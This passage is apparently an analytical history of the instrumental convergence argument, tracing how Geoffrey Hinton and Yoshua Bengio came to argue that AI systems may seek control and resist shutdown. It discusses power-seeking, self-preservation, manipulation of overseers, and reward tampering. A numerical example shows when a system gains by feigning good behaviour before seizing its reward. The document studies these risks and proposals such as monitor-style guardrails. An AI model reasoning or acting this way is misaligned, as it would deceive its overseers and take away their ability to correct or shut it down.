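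Russell took the problem behind the off-switch game from the argument he credits to Omohundro, but the tools he used on it were largely his own or his field's. He had introduced inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer what an agent values from what it does, in 1998, ten years before *The Basic AI Drives*, and the value of information is a standard part of decision theory. He used these tools to re-derive the familiar conclusion as a special case, in which a robot certain of its objective gains nothing from leaving the switch in human hands, and to find a condition under which the conclusion fails. The game is better evidence than the coffee example that Russell had tested the argument for himself, since he could not have found where it fails without working through its premises.

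## Geoffrey Hinton on control as a subgoal

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023, aged 75, and began warning the public that AI systems might take control from people. Unlike Russell, he made his case mostly in interviews and at conferences, where speakers have little time for each point and rarely give references. He offered no toy model or theorem, but he kept repeating the same few sentences, which are consistent enough that an argument can be reconstructed from them.

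### From robot soldiers to ordinary assistants

In an interview that week for the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, Hinton was asked what bad actors might do with AI. He imagined someone like Vladimir Putin giving robots the ability to create their own subgoals, and said the robots might eventually adopt the subgoal of getting more power. He called this a nightmare scenario and a worst case.

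Two days after the New York Times reported his resignation, Hinton spoke at a conference hosted by MIT Technology Review. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton said people have inherent motives, such as finding food and staying alive, and machines have none. He worried that sooner or later someone would wire into machines the ability to create subgoals, which some versions of the technology already had. A system with that ability would quickly realise that control is a good subgoal, because it helps achieve the others.

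Hinton gave the fullest version on American television on 5 May, in an interview transcribed in PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023). The interviewer, Geoff Bennett, asked why a machine would want to manipulate people, and whether that would require some form of sentience. Hinton set sentience aside and described an AI that is given a goal and the ability to create subgoals, much as someone who wants to get to the airport creates the subgoal of finding a taxi. He said the AI will notice that one subgoal, getting more control, makes it easier to achieve all the other goals people have given it.

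The version Hinton gave the BBC involved a bad actor. In the version he later gave PBS, the user asks for something he called perfectly reasonable, and the trouble comes from how the machine goes about it. This is a much stronger claim, because nobody has to intend any harm. It is also the version that amounts to instrumental convergence, since the machine's final goal makes no difference.

At the Collision technology conference in Toronto in June, Hinton again contrasted people with machines. CTV News' *Godfather of AI shares 6 ways the tech might harm humans* reports his view that people have a strong built-in urge to obtain control, whereas an AI could "derive" the value of control. This differs from the idea that intelligent machines will have an appetite for power.

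In the autumn he explained why anyone would let machines set their own subgoals. In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, he compared an AI system to soldiers whose general tells them to defeat the other side but not where each should point his gun. He argued that people who want a machine to be effective will have to delegate in the same way, and noted that some technology companies already let AI acquire server space without human approval. CP24's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says the world is heeding warnings* (2023) quotes a shorter version from October, in which getting more power is the "very obvious subgoal" for anyone who wants to get anything done. In November, Rothman's New Yorker profile, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built* (2023), quoted him calling control "a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals". He mentioned Putin again in that interview,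 but now added that even a benign autonomous system could wreak havoc.

Hinton was still using the airport example in January 2025, when he applied it to AI agents in an interview with the British radio station LBC, according to a course handout from Université Paris 1 (2025). These agents carry out tasks such as placing orders online as well as answering questions. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that August, he said a smart agent would soon develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control.

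### Which premises he states

The general argument has four premises: the system has a goal, it has foresight, shutdown or lack of control would cause it a loss, and nothing outweighs that loss. Hinton states the first explicitly and says that people supply the goal. This is his answer to anyone who thinks a machine would need desires of its own before it could be dangerous.

He also has an unusually minimal idea of wanting. He told Rothman that feelings are a way of talking about inclinations to action, and gave the example of a robot he had seen in 1973. It had to assemble a toy car from blocks, but its vision system could not recognise blocks in a pile, so it bashed the pile and spread them over the table. Hinton thought anyone would call a person who did that frustrated. On this view, saying that a machine "wants" control means only that it is inclined to act in ways that get it control.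 Omohundro had used the word in a similarly minimal sense.

Hinton focuses mostly on planning. He expects designers to give systems the ability to create subgoals, and he uses the example of the soldiers to explain why. Russell simply assumes that his coffee robot is intelligent enough to foresee being switched off, whereas Hinton predicts that companies will build systems that plan for themselves because such systems are more useful. This prediction makes his argument harder to dismiss as a puzzle about a badly designed robot.

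His support for the third premise is the remark that more power makes it easier to get things done. The airport example shows that this is less simple than it sounds. A taxi to the airport might cost 50 dollars and a car 30,000. Someone who flies once should take the taxi, since a car would be a ridiculous amount of control to acquire for one trip. Someone who has to make the trip every day recovers the price of the car after 600 trips, leaving aside fuel and repairs. In general, suppose that some form of control costs c to acquire and raises the chance of success by g on each of N tasks, each of which is worth 1 to the system. Acquiring it pays only if

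N × g > c.

If control raises the chance of success on each task by one percentage point, it is worth a tenth of a task to a system with ten tasks and a hundred tasks to a system with ten thousand. Hinton's argument therefore depends heavily on his phrase about "all the other goals" that people have given the machine, which assumes one lasting agent that has many goals and counts success on all of them. A chatbot that treats every conversation as separate, with no stake in the next one, has only one task to consider and may as well do it without seeking control first. An agent that runs a company's purchasing for years is closer to what Hinton has in mind.

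The cost c of taking control matters as much as the benefit. It is high for a machine that people can outwit, but Hinton thinks it would be low for one much cleverer than they are, because it could get its way by talking. He told PBS that a two-year-old choosing between peas and cauliflower doesn't realise that he could refuse both. A machine trained on everything people have written, including Machiavelli and every novel, would know a lot about manipulation. When Toronto Life's writer suggested turning it off, Hinton answered that it would convince the person at the switch not to, just as an adult in a world run by two-year-olds could win power by promising free candy. I. J. Good had reached a similar conclusion in 1970 with the example of a machine that picks its own operators.

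None of this shows how much control a machine would seek. Renting another server and governing a country are both forms of control, and a system might find the first worthwhile and the second pointless. Hinton called the wish for more control the beginning of a slippery slope, but he says less about the slope than about any other part of his argument. A machine would keep seeking more control if c were fairly low and its list of tasks were long. If the list were short or c were high, it would stop after gaining a little.

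Hinton leaves the fourth premise implicit. In the PBS version, the machine decides to get a lot more power to achieve its reasonable goal, and he doesn't mention that its objective might also count against taking power. He came closest to stating the premise later in the same interview, when he said some defence departments would not want "be nice to people" as a machine's first rule. So he accepted that such a rule would help, but doubted that everyone would include it. Fortune reports his later proposal to give machines something like a maternal instinct, which would also address this premise.

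Yann LeCun disputed the same premise from the opposite direction. He told Rothman that it would be relatively easy to design systems whose objectives align with human ones. If he is right, c is large whenever control would harm people, so the machine leaves them alone. This conflicts with Hinton's argument. LeCun also repeated his old point that intelligence brings no desire to dominate, this time attributing that desire to testosterone, but Hinton's argument doesn't depend on it. When the interviewer at Collision raised LeCun's general optimism, Hinton replied that he was not convinced a good AI could stop a bad one from getting control, according to the University of Toronto's *Risks of artificial intelligence must be considered as the technology evolves*. LeCun had relied heavily on such defenders in his 2019 debate with Russell.

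### Staying alive

In his May 2023 interviews with the BBC and PBS, Hinton discussed power and control but didn't mention survival. By October he was also speaking about shutdown. Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*, reported his prediction that a rogue AI would manipulate people to stop them from switching it off. A system that is switched off can't control anything or complete tasks, so any reason to seek control is also a reason to stay on. Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee robot illustrate the same reasoning, though those examples begin with shutdown rather than control.

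Reporters don't always explain that Hinton describes control as a subgoal that follows from an AI's other goals. Fortune's article says that superintelligent AI will have a strong desire to survive and gain more control. A reader would take that for an instinct, but Hinton said in 2023 that machines have no inherent motives.

His views on digital minds complicate the point about survival. He has often said that AI systems are immortal in a way that people are not. If a computer breaks, engineers can run the same weights (the numerical connection strengths in which a neural network stores what it has learned) on another machine. Shutting down one computer therefore does little to thwart such a system's goals, as long as somebody keeps the weights and will run them again on the same job. The system would still have reason to prevent deletion, a long interruption, or retraining that changed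 its goals. Bostrom had similarly argued that software has little reason to preserve any particular body. Hinton seems to use immortality mainly to explain why digital intelligence may prevail over biological intelligence, so he leaves the complication unresolved.

### Competition for computing power

Hinton has a separate argument for self-preservation that doesn't rely on planning. AI agents may come to compete with one another for computing power. If some are slightly more self-interested than the rest, they will get more of it and outcompete the others.

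This is natural selection, and a small calculation shows how little self-interest it needs. Suppose that one agent in a hundred has a slight tendency to hold on to computing power, and that as a result agents of this kind run 5 per cent more copies of themselves in each round than the others do. After n rounds, the ratio of self-interested agents to the rest is

(1/99) × 1.05ⁿ.

After about 94 rounds, half of all running agents are self-interested, and after 188 rounds, 99 per cent are. With an advantage of only 1 per cent, it takes about 460 rounds to reach half, which may not be long for software.

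The agents in this story don't have to know what is happening. An agent might fail to release memory when it finishes a job, or tend to answer requests in ways that lead to more requests, without having a model of its own shutdown or any idea that computing power is useful. Rothman describes the spiders at Hinton's cottage, whose webs covered the windows although the spiders had no wish to dominate anything, and ant colonies that kill their competitors in vast numbers without "wanting" to. He raised them as a comment on the dispute with LeCun, and they fit this argument better than the one about subgoals.

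| | Subgoal argument | Competition argument |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent needs | A goal and the ability to plan | A slight tendency to gather computing power, which its copies share |
| What the surroundings need | Control makes the task easier, and people can't cheaply prevent it | Scarce computing power goes to the agents that take it |
| What results | A means to an end, which lapses when it stops being useful | A built-in tendency, which persists even when useless |
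| What would prevent it | An objective that outweighs the gain from control | People deciding which agents get computing power and which they copy |

The competition argument thus concludes that machines could acquire the instinct Hinton says they lack. The two claims are compatible because he was talking about machines as designers make them, and selection would act afterwards. LeCun's point about testosterone can also be used to support the argument. He traces the urge to dominate to biology, but that urge evolved through competition. If agents compete in a similar way, they could acquire a similar urge without anyone designing it.

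The argument is weakest where it assumes that computing power goes to whichever agents take it. At present, companies allocate most of it, and they copy the models that customers pay for. This is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, and it may favour obedience. Engineers would treat an agent that hoarded memory as faulty and fix it. The argument becomes stronger as agents acquire resources without approval, as in the server space example. A company under commercial pressure might also keep an agent that takes slightly more resources than it should, because it gets more done.

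Hinton's own description of digital minds raises another difficulty. He often points out that ten thousand copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it. Copies that share weights and pool their knowledge look more like parts of one organism than like rivals. Selection would have to act between different models, or between versions that have drifted apart, so there would be fewer competitors and perhaps fewer rounds of selection than the calculation suggests.

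### Why he changed his mind

Hinton's 2023 accounts agree with one another and are nearly all about how capable machines had become. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. The Daily Dot repeats his statement to the New York Times that he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or even longer.

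Hinton told Toronto Life that the switch resulted from a failed project. In his last years at Google he was trying to reduce the energy that AI consumes by making it work more like a brain, which stores its knowledge in its physical connections and runs on very little power. According to Rothman, Hinton called the approach "mortal computing" because the knowledge would be lost with the hardware. As his systems became more like brains, they got worse. They passed on knowledge slowly, as a teacher does, while conventional networks could copy it across thousands of computers. After some fifty years of believing that the brain would stay ahead for the foreseeable future, he concluded that digital intelligence might be better.

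The language models were a more vivid example of the same point. Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review met Hinton in London four days before the news of his resignation, and Happist's *AI 대부, 제프리 힌튼이 인공지능을 두려워하는 이유를 설명하는 제프리 힌튼 인터뷰* (2023), a Korean translation of the interview, describes his astonishment at what GPT-4 could do. Hinton also told Rothman about an email in which he had called Fox News an "oxy moron". ChatGPT explained the joke and, after he pointed out the space, the allusion to the drug OxyContin.

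All of this bears on when machines will be able to outwit people, and is evidence for the second premise and for a low c. It gives no reason to think that a clever machine would seek control, and someone who had never heard of instrumental convergence could have changed their mind about capabilities in the same way. Hinton's well-known account of his change of mind therefore explains almost nothing about the history of his subgoal argument.

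### What he had heard by then

*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes a meeting at the Royal Society in London where Hinton and Bostrom both spoke. As it wound down, Khatchadourian found them talking in a crowd of researchers. Hinton said that he did not expect AI to be achieved for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and that he was in the camp that is hopeless. Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton replied that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton admitted that the prospect of discovery was too sweet.

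Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI. Hinton said this was like asking if a child can control his parents. A baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, he said, but less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He was therefore pessimistic about control at least eight years before he left Google, and in 2023 he mostly changed his estimate of when such AI would arrive. In 2015, however, he reasoned directly from superior ability to control, as Turing had in 1951. In the published conversation, he doesn't mention that a machine might seek control in order to do its job.

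A few pages before quoting Hinton, Khatchadourian's profile explains Bostrom's "instrumental goals", including resistance to shutdown, using the example of a system that only has to win a game. People tend to read magazine articles that quote them, so Hinton may well have met the argument there, credited to Bostrom, in November 2015. He probably had other chances to encounter it, since LeCun, his former student and collaborator, and Bengio both took part in the public debate with Russell in 2019.

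By 2023, people close to Hinton were also working on AI safety. His Toronto colleague David Duvenaud specialised in it, and Ilya Sutskever, his former student and business partner, was co-leading a team at OpenAI whose task was to keep superintelligent systems under human control. The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google* (2023) reports that an academic colleague convinced Hinton to speak out, though that colleague may have had no part in his argument about control. Hinton also commented on a draft of an essay about rogue AI that Bengio published later in May 2023. This shows that the two men were in contact on the subject, but the essay appeared after the BBC interview, so it can't by itself be the source of what Hinton had already said.

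In *Geoffrey Hinton*, a New Yorker podcast episode, he called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks", implying that others had worried about them earlier. But he credited nobody with the subgoal idea when he explained it to the BBC and PBS, and it is unclear whether he had read Omohundro's papers or *Superintelligence* by then.

Hinton's vocabulary seems to come mostly from his own field. He said "subgoal" where Bostrom wrote "instrumental", and he illustrated it with a trip to the airport, a stock planning problem since John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, used it in the late 1950s. In these explanations he does not use paperclips, chess robots, Bostrom's five categories or the idea that a machine would protect its goals from alteration. He emphasizes control, which neither Omohundro nor Bostrom used as a heading.

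On PBS, Hinton introduced the danger of a reasonable goal as "the alignment worry". Alignment, meaning making an AI's aims match human ones, is a term from AI safety research. By 2023 it was used throughout the industry, so his use of it shows only that he had been listening to people who discussed the problem. His description of control as a subgoal that helps with almost all goals is also very close to a plain-English version of Bostrom's thesis, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because it is hard to see how else anyone could put the idea briefly.

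Hinton had probably met the conclusion before 2023, possibly several times, and he seems to have explained it in terms he had used all his working life. We can't tell from interviews whether he also worked out the steps again for himself. There are so few steps that a researcher who knows what a subgoal is could do this quickly and leave no record. He added a reason to expect machines that set their own subgoals, the one about generals and soldiers, which suggests that he had at least thought about the premises.

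The competition argument has a different source. The idea that selection favours the more self-interested competitor is ordinary evolutionary biology, and Hinton, whose father was an entomologist, would not have needed to read about AI risk to think of it.

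## Yoshua Bengio on self-preservation

In May 2023, a few weeks after Hinton left Google, Yoshua Bengio set out his own case in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a post on his website. He numbered his definitions, hypotheses and claims, and answered objections to them. Hinton had commented on a draft, but the post is far more systematic than anything Hinton had said in interviews.

Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He assumed that machines can match human intelligence, because brains are machines too. He also assumed that a computer with human learning abilities would surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read the whole internet fairly quickly. He concluded that people could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals, which would be potentially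 rogue unless those goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.

This conclusion is, as Bengio wrote, basically a consequence of his definitions, because "potentially rogue" only means that a system could do great harm. To show that harm is likely, he needed reasons why a machine would turn against people, and he gave several in the rest of the post.

### Routes to a rogue machine

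The quickest route to a rogue AI is through a person who wants one. Bengio thought that someone with the means and enough hatred could order a capable system to destroy humanity, and he noted that users had found ways around ChatGPT's restrictions within months. This danger does not depend on self-preservation, because the system would need no motive of its own to follow such orders. His other routes could produce a rogue AI even if its makers meant no harm.

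He described one of these in a single sentence. To maximise an entity's chances of achieving many of its goals, he wrote, "the ability to understand and control its environment is a subgoal" that naturally arises. This is instrumental convergence, and the post contains all four premises:

1. The system has goals. People supply them, and the system forms subgoals of its own because it has to work out how to reach them.
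2. It can foresee and plan, since Bengio assumed that it is more intelligent than people.
3. A lack of control over its surroundings lowers its chance of success.
4. Its goals don't strictly include human well-being, so nothing in them outweighs what it gains by taking control.

Bengio defended the fourth premise at the greatest length. He imagined people asking an AI to fix climate change without being clear enough about what counts as harm. The AI designs a virus that decimates the population, because people are the main obstacle. He also answered the objection that engineers may learn to align such systems. He replied that they don't yet know how, and that the difference in power between the AI and people could amplify a slight misalignment.

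His examples of this route involve resources and obstacles. An AI might turn most of the planet into a giant computer to do its job better. A military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer systems might decide that it needs more experience and data, and see the enemy's people as obstacles. The post doesn't include the step from an ordinary task to resisting shutdown, which Russell's coffee robot made famous. Bengio discusses survival in the remaining routes.

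The term wireheading comes from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to send a pleasurable current into its own brain. The animal soon does nothing else and eventually dies because it stops eating and drinking. Bengio thought an AI might similarly discover how to cheat its reward system. It might then do anything to keep the reward coming, and any rules people had given it would become insignificant by comparison.

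The animal dies because it doesn't foresee that starvation will end the pleasure. An AI that could plan would foresee that a shutdown would end its reward, and would have reason to prevent one. Wireheading is therefore a special case of instrumental convergence, in which reward is the final goal and survival is a subgoal that serves it. Bengio added an explanation of how a machine trained to do something useful could end up with reward as its final goal.

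Bengio compared such machines to corporations. Society wants companies to provide useful goods without doing harm, but the instruction it can enforce is to maximise profit within the law. Companies find loopholes, and they lobby for laws that suit them, which he regarded as a form of wireheading. Some pollute and pay the fine because the fine, the cost c in the general inequality, is smaller than the profit.

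Bengio's next route is competition, for which he cited Dan Hendrycks's 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Companies, armies and hobbyists try many variants of AI systems, keep the more powerful ones and share the recipes. In Hinton's version, agents seize computing power from one another, and one could object that people decide where computing power goes. Bengio's version avoids this objection because people do the selecting. But they would be selecting for performance, which favours more capable and autonomous systems and doesn't obviously favour self-interested ones. In the post, survival becomes the dominant goal only if wireheading also appears. Competition is therefore not a form of instrumental convergence, though it makes the first two premises more likely to hold.

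The last route to self-preservation is deliberate design. Many researchers like the idea of building human-like creatures with emotions and even consciousness. Evolution gave every animal a strong survival instinct, and Bengio argued that engineers should avoid giving one to machines that might become more intelligent than their makers. Such a drive would be a final goal, like Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, so it isn't instrumental convergence either.

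### How training could produce the goal

By 2025 self-preservation had become central to Bengio's case. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) expected it in AI agents mainly because it is useful for almost any other goal, citing Omohundro. They then asked how systems trained by current methods would come to have dangerous goals.

Developers train these systems partly to imitate human text and partly through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning can go wrong when people reward the wrong thing. An AI told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases might score best by eliminating all life. It can also go wrong when the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When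 the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

The paper's most distinctive argument concerns reward tampering, which the 2023 post called wireheading. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by giving it fish. Once the cub is an adult grizzly, it may realise that it can simply take the fish, and it then has no reason to care about the tricks. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory. A system that understood its own training would see that every past success came with a high number in that location, and that writing a high number there directly would work better than doing any task.

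The reasoning behind what such a system would do next is easier to follow with numbers, which the paper leaves out. Suppose that a system can receive at most 1 unit of reward per step, that honest work earns it 0.3 on average, and that it values each step at 0.99 of the one before. Honest work for ever is worth

0.3 / (1 − 0.99) = 30,

and permanent control of the reward is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If an attempt to seize control succeeds with probability q and otherwise ends in shutdown, the attempt is worth 100q, so it beats honest work whenever q is above 0.3.

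The system may do better by waiting. An attempt now with a 40 per cent chance of success is worth 40. If 50 steps of good behaviour would raise the chance to 90 per cent, the system earns about 12 while it waits and can expect about 54 from the later attempt, for a total of 66. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the mere possibility of future tampering gives an AI reason to preserve itself and to deceive people in the meantime.

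They also warned that an AI that knows a new version will replace it might act urgently, even if it isn't sure its plan will work. In the example, suppose the system will be replaced after 10 steps unless it takes control first. Honest work is then worth only about 2.9, so trying to take control is the better option even with a 3 per cent chance of success.

Tampering also undermines the usual defence of penalising disobedience, because a system that controls its reward can erase a penalty delivered as a low reward. According to the 2025 paper, 2022 theoretical work by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne shows that tampering is the optimal policy under mild assumptions. Cohen is also the second author of the 2025 paper.

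The argument depends on the system caring about reward itself, and the coin experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would. The agent in that experiment had learned to go to the end of the level. Even if it had understood its own hardware, storing a high reward value in memory would not have helped it get there, just as tampering does not help Omohundro's chess program when its utility refers to games actually won. Bengio and colleagues argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent would settle on reward because reward explains all its past successes. This suggests that such a system is possible, but it does not show that training usually produces one. An agent with some other goal would still have reason to avoid shutdown, since being shut down would usually keep it from achieving that goal.

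The paper also considers why developers couldn't just add a safety goal to the main one. It accepts that a perfectly specified safety goal would largely remove the danger, but argues that the two goals would probably conflict and that a capable system would look for loopholes in the safety goal, as companies do in tax law.

If a self-preserving system did emerge, the authors expected it to come into conflict with people, because they can switch it off. It would have reason to end its dependence on them, and to hide its aims until it could do so. The authors thought people might strike a bargain with it, but that the bargain would last only while neither side could be sure of winning.

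Imitation is another route to self-preservation, which the 2023 post did not include. Human text is full of people trying to stay alive, and a system that learns to continue such text may learn the same tendency. In a talk that April, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) called this a plausible source of some of the self-preserving behaviour that researchers had observed. Like a drive that designers build in, a tendency learned this way doesn't depend on survival being useful. A system could have it without planning anything, and in that case its developers might weaken it by changing the training data.

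### An AI without goals

Each proposed remedy for instrumental convergence targets one of the premises. LeCun relied on the fourth and wanted safeguards in the machine's objective. Russell's off-switch game removes the third, since the robot treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that its plan was bad. Bengio targeted the first by proposing Scientist AI, a system that would try to understand the world but have no goals to pursue in it.

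The Scientist AI has two parts, one that generates theories to explain data and one that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. In his April talk, Bengio compared current training to teaching an actor to imitate people or to please them. He would rather train a psychologist, who asks why people say what they do. If a job applicant says "I agree with you", an imitator learns that applicants say such things. The Scientist AI would record as true only that the applicant said it, then weigh possible explanations, such as that the applicant wants the job.

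Bengio's most immediate use for such a system is as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI would cause harm, and block the action if that probability were too high. This requires good prediction but no goals. Suppose the other AI proposes releasing a new chemical, and two theories fit the evidence equally well, but one puts the chance of serious harm at 0.1 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. A system that relied only on the first theory would allow the release. One that averaged the two would estimate the chance at about 10 per cent and block the release if the limit were 1 per cent. Because people can't define harm precisely either, Bengio and colleagues wanted the guardrail to block any action too likely to violate even one plausible interpretation of the safety rules.

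It is less obvious that a pure predictor would stay free of goals. Russell had argued that a machine rewarded for accurate answers has an incentive to control the people who question it. A forecast can also make itself come true, as when a prediction about an election changes how people vote. The paper proposes using a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on what happens in the real world, and asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. The paper also predicts that more computing power would make the system safer by bringing it closer to the single correct solution of its training problem.

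Nothing in the Scientist AI's design prevents people from turning it into an agent. They could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this and left preventing it to security measures and the law. Bengio said "We're not going to be able to do that" when he was asked in the talk how to persuade companies not to build agents at all.

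### Warnings of 2025 and 2026, and LeCun's reply

In June 2025 Bengio publicly launched LawZero, a non-profit he had started by April to build the Scientist AI. In the announcement he listed self-preservation, deception, cheating, lying and hacking among the behaviours that worried him in current models (Fortune, 2025). That winter he told the Guardian that AI models "already show signs of self-preservation in experimental settings" and that giving them legal rights would mean people weren't allowed to shut them down. Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* quoted the interview and objected that the behaviour was probably a result of patterns in the training data and of models' difficulty in following instructions. Bengio had himself suggested the training-data explanation in April. Engineers would have to deal with the behaviour whatever its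 cause, but only the instrumental explanation predicts that it will strengthen as systems get better at planning.

In February 2026, at the launch of the second International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi the same month, and Yann LeCun responded with a post whose opening lines appear on a blog, *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). According to LeCun, Bengio wants AI systems to make predictions without any goal, because goals would give them drives and desires and could bias them dangerously.

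LeCun wants to build machines with goals. In a talk in Paris a year earlier, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he called for systems that learn mental models of the world and can plan actions "so as to fulfill an objective". Such systems would satisfy the first two premises by design. Their safety would then depend on safeguards in the objective, and LeCun had said in 2019 that it would be stupid to leave these out. Bengio prefers a machine without goals because, in his view, nobody knows how to write those safeguards completely. According to the 2025 paper, a foolproof specification could require an exponentially long list of unacceptable behaviours.

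LeCun's summary makes Bengio's position sound more absolute than it is. Bengio expects companies to keep building agents and wants his predictor to supervise them. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that it would be enough to "bake honesty into AI" to make it safe. According to Wiblin's summary, Bengio now believes that the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. If so, he and LeCun both foresee machines that act towards objectives, but disagree about whether an objective is safe in a system whose understanding of the world was trained separately from any goal. Wiblin also reports that critics think the approach would be less solid in practice than in theory and might arrive too late to matter.

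Bengio's latest full statement of the argument is *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026 after a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped containment and launched cyberattacks. He wrote that nobody gives these systems the goal of surviving, but that survival, knowledge and control are "stepping stones toward almost any other goal", and that imitation may reinforce the tendency. He said that words such as "seek" and "try" were shorthand for a mechanism, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight. Five days later, BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026) reported his call for guardrails like those on nuclear weapons.

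### Where Bengio got the argument

Bengio's views before 2023 are easier to trace than Hinton's. In an interview for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of conversations with AI researchers, Martin Ford asked him about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings of superintelligent AI. Bengio said he wasn't concerned and called such scenarios "not realistic". He thought it was fine for some people to study the question, and allowed that things might be different in a few decades. Neither man mentioned subgoals, so it's unclear from the interview whether Bengio knew the instrumental convergence argument, though he had not yet reached its conclusion.

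Bengio had certainly met the argument by the following year, when he joined the public debate on Facebook between Russell and LeCun. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves Bengio's summary of Russell's view, that dangerous behaviour could arise from imperfect alignment and "instrumental subgoals set by the machine to achieve its official goals". The 2023 post likewise uses "instrumental goal" for a subgoal that an AI chooses in order to do what people asked. Russell also named Omohundro, the argument's originator, in the thread, so Bengio would have seen the name if he read the whole discussion.

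Other parts of the post go back to the same debate. In 2019, while describing Russell's view, Bengio compared machines that exploit gaps in their instructions to powerful corporations that act legally but immorally. He said that the harm from misalignment grows with the power of whoever is misaligned, and he used this point in 2023 to answer the main objection. He also liked Russell's idea of a machine that is uncertain about people's objectives and avoids actions that might hurt them. The guardrail applies similar caution to another system's actions.

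Bengio reached a much milder conclusion in 2019. He found it unclear whether people could solve the alignment problem, but reasonable to think they would in future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and that Russell wasn't, given what was at stake.

None of the numbered references in Bengio's 2023 post supports its sentence about control as a subgoal, and the post cites neither Omohundro nor *Superintelligence*. Bengio cited Russell's *Human Compatible* for research on alignment, a paper by Roman Yampolskiy for wireheading, and Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, for AI systems that only answer questions. He cited Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world" for its discussion of a global surveillance state as a defence against dangerous technology, an idea he rejected. Gebru pointed out that he had cited Bostrom,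 and she was right that he was reading rationalist writers, but this citation has nothing to do with instrumental convergence.

Bengio credited "the AI safety literature" with many examples of unintended consequences, including the planet turned into a computer. That story is older than the literature's usual starting point, because Minsky's supposed remark about the Riemann hypothesis has the same plot and Yudkowsky's 2001 book discusses it. Bengio's use of the example makes it very unlikely that he worked out this route alone. The 2025 paper explicitly cites Omohundro, Bostrom's article and book, and a 2002 work by Yudkowsky, but it has thirteen authors, so the references may reflect his colleagues' reading as much as his own.

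Bengio doesn't name anyone in these texts who persuaded him. In the April 2025 talk, he said he had known some of the arguments from "a number of books" and from talking to people, but hadn't taken them seriously. After ChatGPT, he realized that AI was moving much faster than he and his colleagues had expected. He thought about his children and his grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years, and he attributed his change of mind to "love, not fear". In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an October letter to researchers, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had long "minimized the arguments of some of my colleagues". He blamed motivated reasoning, saying he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm.

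Bengio says he heard the arguments first and accepted them later, which rules out his having derived them independently more firmly than any citation could. He may have changed his mind more gradually than he remembers. In his 2019 comments he already treated the danger as a serious research problem, only a year after dismissing it as science fiction.

People around Bengio may have influenced him, but these connections don't prove it. The post thanks Hinton and David Krueger for commenting on a draft, which doesn't show that either supplied an argument. Krueger studied at Bengio's institute in Montreal and had been writing about existential risk from AI since at least 2020. Gebru suspected Max Tegmark of converting Bengio. *"Godfather" of AI calls out latest models for lying to users* reports that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy gave money to LawZero,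 and that many of the donors subscribe to effective altruism. Those gifts came two years after the post, so they can't explain it.

| Route to self-preservation or control | Instrumental convergence? | Likely source | Bengio's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control as a subgoal | Yes | Russell in 2019, and the safety literature | Restatement |
| Seizing the reward | Yes, for one final goal | Yampolskiy, then Cohen's theoretical work | Restatement in 2023, re-derivation after contact in 2025 |
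| Competition among AI systems | No | Hendrycks | Restatement of a different argument |
| A drive that people build in | No | Science fiction and biology | Addition |
| Imitation of human text | No | How developers train language models | Addition |

Only the reward argument changed status between 2023 and 2025. The post describes wireheading by analogy with addicts and companies. The paper explains why a system trained by reinforcement would come to pursue its reward, why it would wait, and why it would then need to survive. This adds more than a new example to the argument, though Cohen had proved the central result before he and Bengio published together.

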